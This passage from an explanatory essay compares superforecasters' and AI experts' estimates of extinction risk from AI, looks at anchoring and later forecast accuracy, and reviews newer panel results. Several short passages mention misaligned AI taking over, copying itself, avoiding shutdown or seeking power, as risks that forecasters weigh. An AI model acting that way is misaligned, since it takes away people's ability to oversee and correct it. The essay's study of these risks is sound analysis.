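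The experts may also have anchored on earlier estimates, starting from a number they had seen and not moving far enough from it. The organisers gave participants a list of seven previous figures for AI risk. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, 0.05% and a range from 0 to 10%. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction fell from 6% to 3%.

Superforecasters saw the same list and gave much lower estimates, so they may be better at resisting an anchor. But an anchor can also keep estimates low. One participant who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22% suspected that others saw Ord's 10% as the "doomer" position and didn't want to seem even crazier.

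### 5% or one in 15 million?

The institute found a much larger effect among the public. It recruited several hundred people through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, and asked them about the same risks. Their median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' estimates and the experts'.

The institute then showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities and asked them to estimate again, this time as odds. The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell to one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to one in 30 million.

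Evidently many people who answer "5%" just mean that something is unlikely. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer she was an optimist about AI and then put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

The lower answers are not reliable either. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. One in 15 million is also about 600 times lower than the 0.004% that both superforecasters and experts gave for natural causes alone, a risk for which there is real data.

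Still, a reference point can help. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American will die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He then told her that the chance of dying from lightning is around one in 300,000. She changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000.

As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not tried this on superforecasters or experts. If their answers shifted even a small fraction as much as the public's did, the shift would be much larger than the gap between 0.38% and 3%.

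### Good forecasters who are worried

Some forecasters with good records are more worried about AI than the superforecasters. Samotsvety, a small team that has done very well in forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100. It published its estimates in September 2022, while the tournament was still going on.

Samotsvety's estimate is about 66 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction, but a takeover that left most people alive would not count as extinction. The Carlsmith panel is a closer comparison. Its medians for the first five steps multiply to about a 0.5% chance that nearly all humans lose power by 2070. Samotsvety's estimate is 50 times as high, and the 30 extra years it covers can hardly explain the whole difference.

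Alexander ran a forecasting contest in 2023 and afterwards singled out a few names whose results looked like real skill: the forecasting website Metaculus, Samotsvety and, more tentatively, Karger and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. All of them except perhaps Karger give higher odds of an AI disaster than the average superforecaster does. The sample is very small, and, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, people who worry about existential risk may be more inclined to take up forecasting. These estimates still make it hard to argue that being good at forecasting leads people to dismiss AI risk.

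The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, below the superforecasters' median, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions had no clear relationship with participants' views on long-term risk.

### Alexander's assessment

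Alexander took the results as a serious challenge to his own 33% estimate. In a July 2023 essay, also released as the Astral Codex Ten Podcast episode *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), he wrote that the study might as well have been designed to make him sweat, because it left him without his usual excuses for ignoring a poll of experts.

Alexander found some reasons for doubt. Many participants, perhaps including some of the AI experts, had probably never come across the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and a couple of months of discussion among a dozen other topics might not have been enough to absorb them. This objection applies less to the Carlsmith reviewers, who were reviewing a long report on the subject. Alexander also thought the sceptics' arguments were the same bad ones he had heard elsewhere. But the sceptics thought much the same of the other side's arguments,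 so this can't settle who was right.

As a compromise, he considered acting on the consensus while still stating his own estimate. If everyone adjusted to the average before speaking, the average would soon contain little independent judgment, and people would count the same opinions several times.

Some of his readers rejected the idea that disagreeing with the tournament was like a passenger telling a pilot how to land. Pilots land planes every day, and everyone can see whether they succeed. One reader thought stock-pickers were a better comparison, because they know far more about the market than most people and still do no better than chance.

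Karger advises checking whether a decision changes when one group's numbers replace the other's, rather than picking a winner. Matt Clancy, who studies the economics of innovation, tried this in a report on whether scientific research does more good than harm, and the answer depended heavily on which group he used. For AI extinction, someone who trusts the two groups equally gets an average of about 1.7%. To get below 1%, they would have to give the superforecasters more than three-quarters of the weight. The superforecasters roughly matched the experts on short-run questions, which does not justify weighting them that heavily.

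## How have the forecasts held up since 2022?

By the Forecasting Research Institute's count, the tournament had 172 questions, and 38 of them had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the 2022 forecasts with those answers, which concern AI, clean energy, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and these experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

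However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

The superforecasters' and experts' errors also differed by subject. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million.

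On AI it did the opposite. Here are the probabilities that each group gave to the results AI systems actually reached.

| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems for school students) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for school students, by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
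| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Participants had some warning because, according to *AI forecasting two years in*, an earlier group of forecasters had already badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU by mid-2022, around the time the tournament began. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed forecasts that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019 and found that they underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research output and economic indicators.

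### How much do the benchmark results count for?

One way to compare the forecasts is to multiply the probabilities each group gave to the actual results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. This gives about 2.3% for the experts (0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435) and 0.13% for the superforecasters (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201), a ratio of about 17 to 1 in the experts' favour. Someone who began with no idea which group understood AI progress better would now be 94% sure it was the experts. Including the Olympiad would raise the ratio to about 65 to 1.

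These ratios are much too high because multiplying the probabilities treats the results as independent. All three results had a common cause, since language models improved faster than people expected at many things at once. Anyone who had known in 2022 how high MATH scores would go would also have raised their forecasts for the other two tests. If a single surprise explains all three results, together they provide little more evidence than one result, and the ratio for any one test is only between about 2:1 and 3.5:1.

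The probabilities are also group averages, which can't simply be multiplied. Suppose half of a group gives each of three results a 40% chance and the other half gives each 2%. The average for each result is 21%, and multiplying the three averages gives about 0.9%. But the first half would give all three together a 6.4% chance and the second half almost none, so the group's average for all three is 3.2%. Correcting for this could move the 17 to 1 in either direction, depending on how much the members of each group disagreed.

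The expert figures may also come from very few people. Hadshar reports that only five AI experts answered the tournament's question about whether world output would ever grow by more than 15% in a year, and their median forecast was 25%. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in the survey after the tournament, the median was 5%.

Still, the experts were closer on all four tests. A ratio of 2 or 3 to 1 is real evidence that they had a better idea of where AI was going, though someone with good reasons to trust the superforecasters could reasonably keep trusting them.

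### Were the accurate forecasters less worried?

The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared how likely each group thought various disasters were by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and long-run estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts had given lower odds of disaster, but those who best predicted events had not, which weakens one piece of evidence for the sceptics. The test is weak, though, because luck has a large effect on anyone's score over 38 questions, which makes a correlation look smaller than it is. Many of the questions also had nothing to do with AI.

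The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is little help in judging the forecasts. The superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of one by 2030 and the AI experts gave 0.35%, so both groups were almost certain it wouldn't happen. If none happens by 2030, that will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.003 to 1.

Other questions that resolve in 2030 should be more informative. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%.

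### The sceptics and the worriers

In April and May 2023, the institute ran an eight-week follow-up debate between 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts, partly to find out whether the two sides disagreed because they expected different things in the near future. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned experts (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 2024). The median concerned expert spent 31 hours on the project, compared with 80 for the median sceptic.

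The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, still leaving a gap of about 20 percentage points. Little of this change came from the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

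Participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics were mostly unpersuaded by theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would move them. Progress in many other AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects made much less difference to either side.

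The sceptics and the concerned group largely agreed about AI's long-run capabilities. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

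The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm in that time, and the concerned group gave 40%. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

So a large part of the disagreement is about timing. But the organisers changed the definition of disaster as well as the deadline, and some people who think AI might make life miserable don't think it will kill everyone. The agreement on 30% to 40% therefore doesn't show agreement about extinction, but it does show that many sceptics were worried by ordinary standards. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

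### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the first results, published in *Introducing LEAP* (2025), superforecasters and experts gave similar answers to most questions. Where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress.

By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The superforecasters also gave an earlier date, 2028 rather than the experts' 2030, for when AI would complete,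 with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours.

The panel also rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts' average rose about half as much, from 7.86 to 8.06.

Even the new forecasts soon looked too low. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest software tasks that AI could do with 80% reliability took a person about an hour and a half. The median superforecaster expected that to rise to three and a half hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

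In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including many from the panel. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Some of the misses were very large. Todd, who was more bullish than most panelists, predicted that AI would solve only 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 94% by September. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was around 2054. In September 2026,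 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. Todd writes that AI "seems to have" solved it, though formal validation could take several years, and that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

Todd attributes some of his own errors to the way benchmark scores tend to rise, on a curve where going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a two-point gain and expects another two points next time will forecast far too low a score.

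Forecasters don't always guess too low, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The same people were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Todd points out that most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now.

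### Does underestimating AI's abilities mean underestimating its dangers?

Some of the tournament's teams explained their low odds of an AI catastrophe by saying that only artificial general intelligence could cause one and that current methods might never produce it. Hadshar quotes one team as writing, "The current AI research is a dead end for AGI." If forecasts of danger depended on doubts like this, those forecasts should rise as the doubts become harder to defend.

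In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 13% chance that AI able to substitute fully for human labour would arrive by 2070, and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if it did. Multiplying these gives 0.13%, more than half of the 0.225% they gave for AI extinction overall. The 13% mostly explains why their extinction estimate had seemed too low for people who expected "advanced AI" by 2060. "Advanced AI" only had to pass a few tests, such as seeming human in a two-hour conversation and playing an old Atari game, so they could expect it long before AI that could do everyone's job.

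The 2026 panel's dates suggest about a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070. Replacing the 13% figure with 60%, and keeping everything else the same, raises the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk to between 0.6% and 0.7%, about three times the original. This is only a rough estimate, partly because the panel's definition leaves out physical work. The new estimate is still well below the 2% that AI experts gave in the same survey as the superforecasters, and the experts underestimated AI too, so their estimate should probably also be higher.

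The true effect could be larger, because the 1% might be too low. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to assume the world usually changes slowly, which made sudden extinction seem unlikely. If superforecasters underestimated AI's progress because of this assumption, they may have underestimated its consequences for the same reason. Faster progress also leaves less time for the regulation and safety research that sceptics were counting on.

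Someone can be wrong about how capable AI will be and still be right that it won't kill people. Yglesias separates worried people's claim that AI will become transformative from their claim that this could lead to extinction. The benchmarks are evidence for the first claim. The sceptics in the 2023 debate mostly already accepted that AI would become transformative, at least by 2100, but they still didn't expect a catastrophe. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, they generally thought the world was more resilient than the worried side did, and the two sides disagreed about how well people would coordinate and regulate AI. High scores in mathematics provide very little evidence about either resilience or regulation.

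People who are good at forecasting AI progress may also be no better than anyone else at predicting how society will respond. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions made in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027. The technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, but the political and cultural ones mostly did not. If danger depends largely on politics, the AI experts' better record on benchmarks is a weak reason to prefer their 3% estimate.

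The newer panel also suggests that people can raise their forecasts of AI capability and stay optimistic. In spring 2026, the superforecasters expected artificial general intelligence slightly sooner than the experts did, but 69.8% of the superforecasters thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts. This question was not about extinction, though, and someone can consistently expect AI to be good for the country and also give it a 1% chance of killing everyone.

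On balance, the superforecasters' mistakes about capability are a reason to raise their 0.38% estimate, perhaps to around 1%. They don't justify the AI experts' figure, let alone 20% or 33%. Justifying those higher figures would take evidence about whether AI systems seek power and whether people can stop them, which is the kind of evidence the sceptics said would change their minds.

### Have Cowen or Tabarrok responded?

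Neither of them appears to have responded to the accuracy study, the 2023 debate or Todd's scoring. The closest thing from Tabarrok is *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026), a September post on Marginal Revolution. It quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that "the Singularity has already started" (the point at which AI begins to transform the world at great speed). The quoted passage is about how far AI has come and does not mention forecasting tournaments.

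Cowen's guess that AI would need only one to two years to match the best human forecasters has been more accurate than the superforecasters' own forecast. In a February 2026 survey discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched the superforecasters.

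Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. This is a reasonable complaint about the exact date, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, including in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition. He adds that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to less ordinary questions, the same problem that human superforecasters have with extinction.

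Cowen expected rapid progress, so the superforecasters' mistakes about AI capability don't count against his own view of AI risk. But those mistakes make the superforecasters less useful to him, because the estimate that best fits his view of the technology is the 1% they gave if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, rather than their overall 0.38%.
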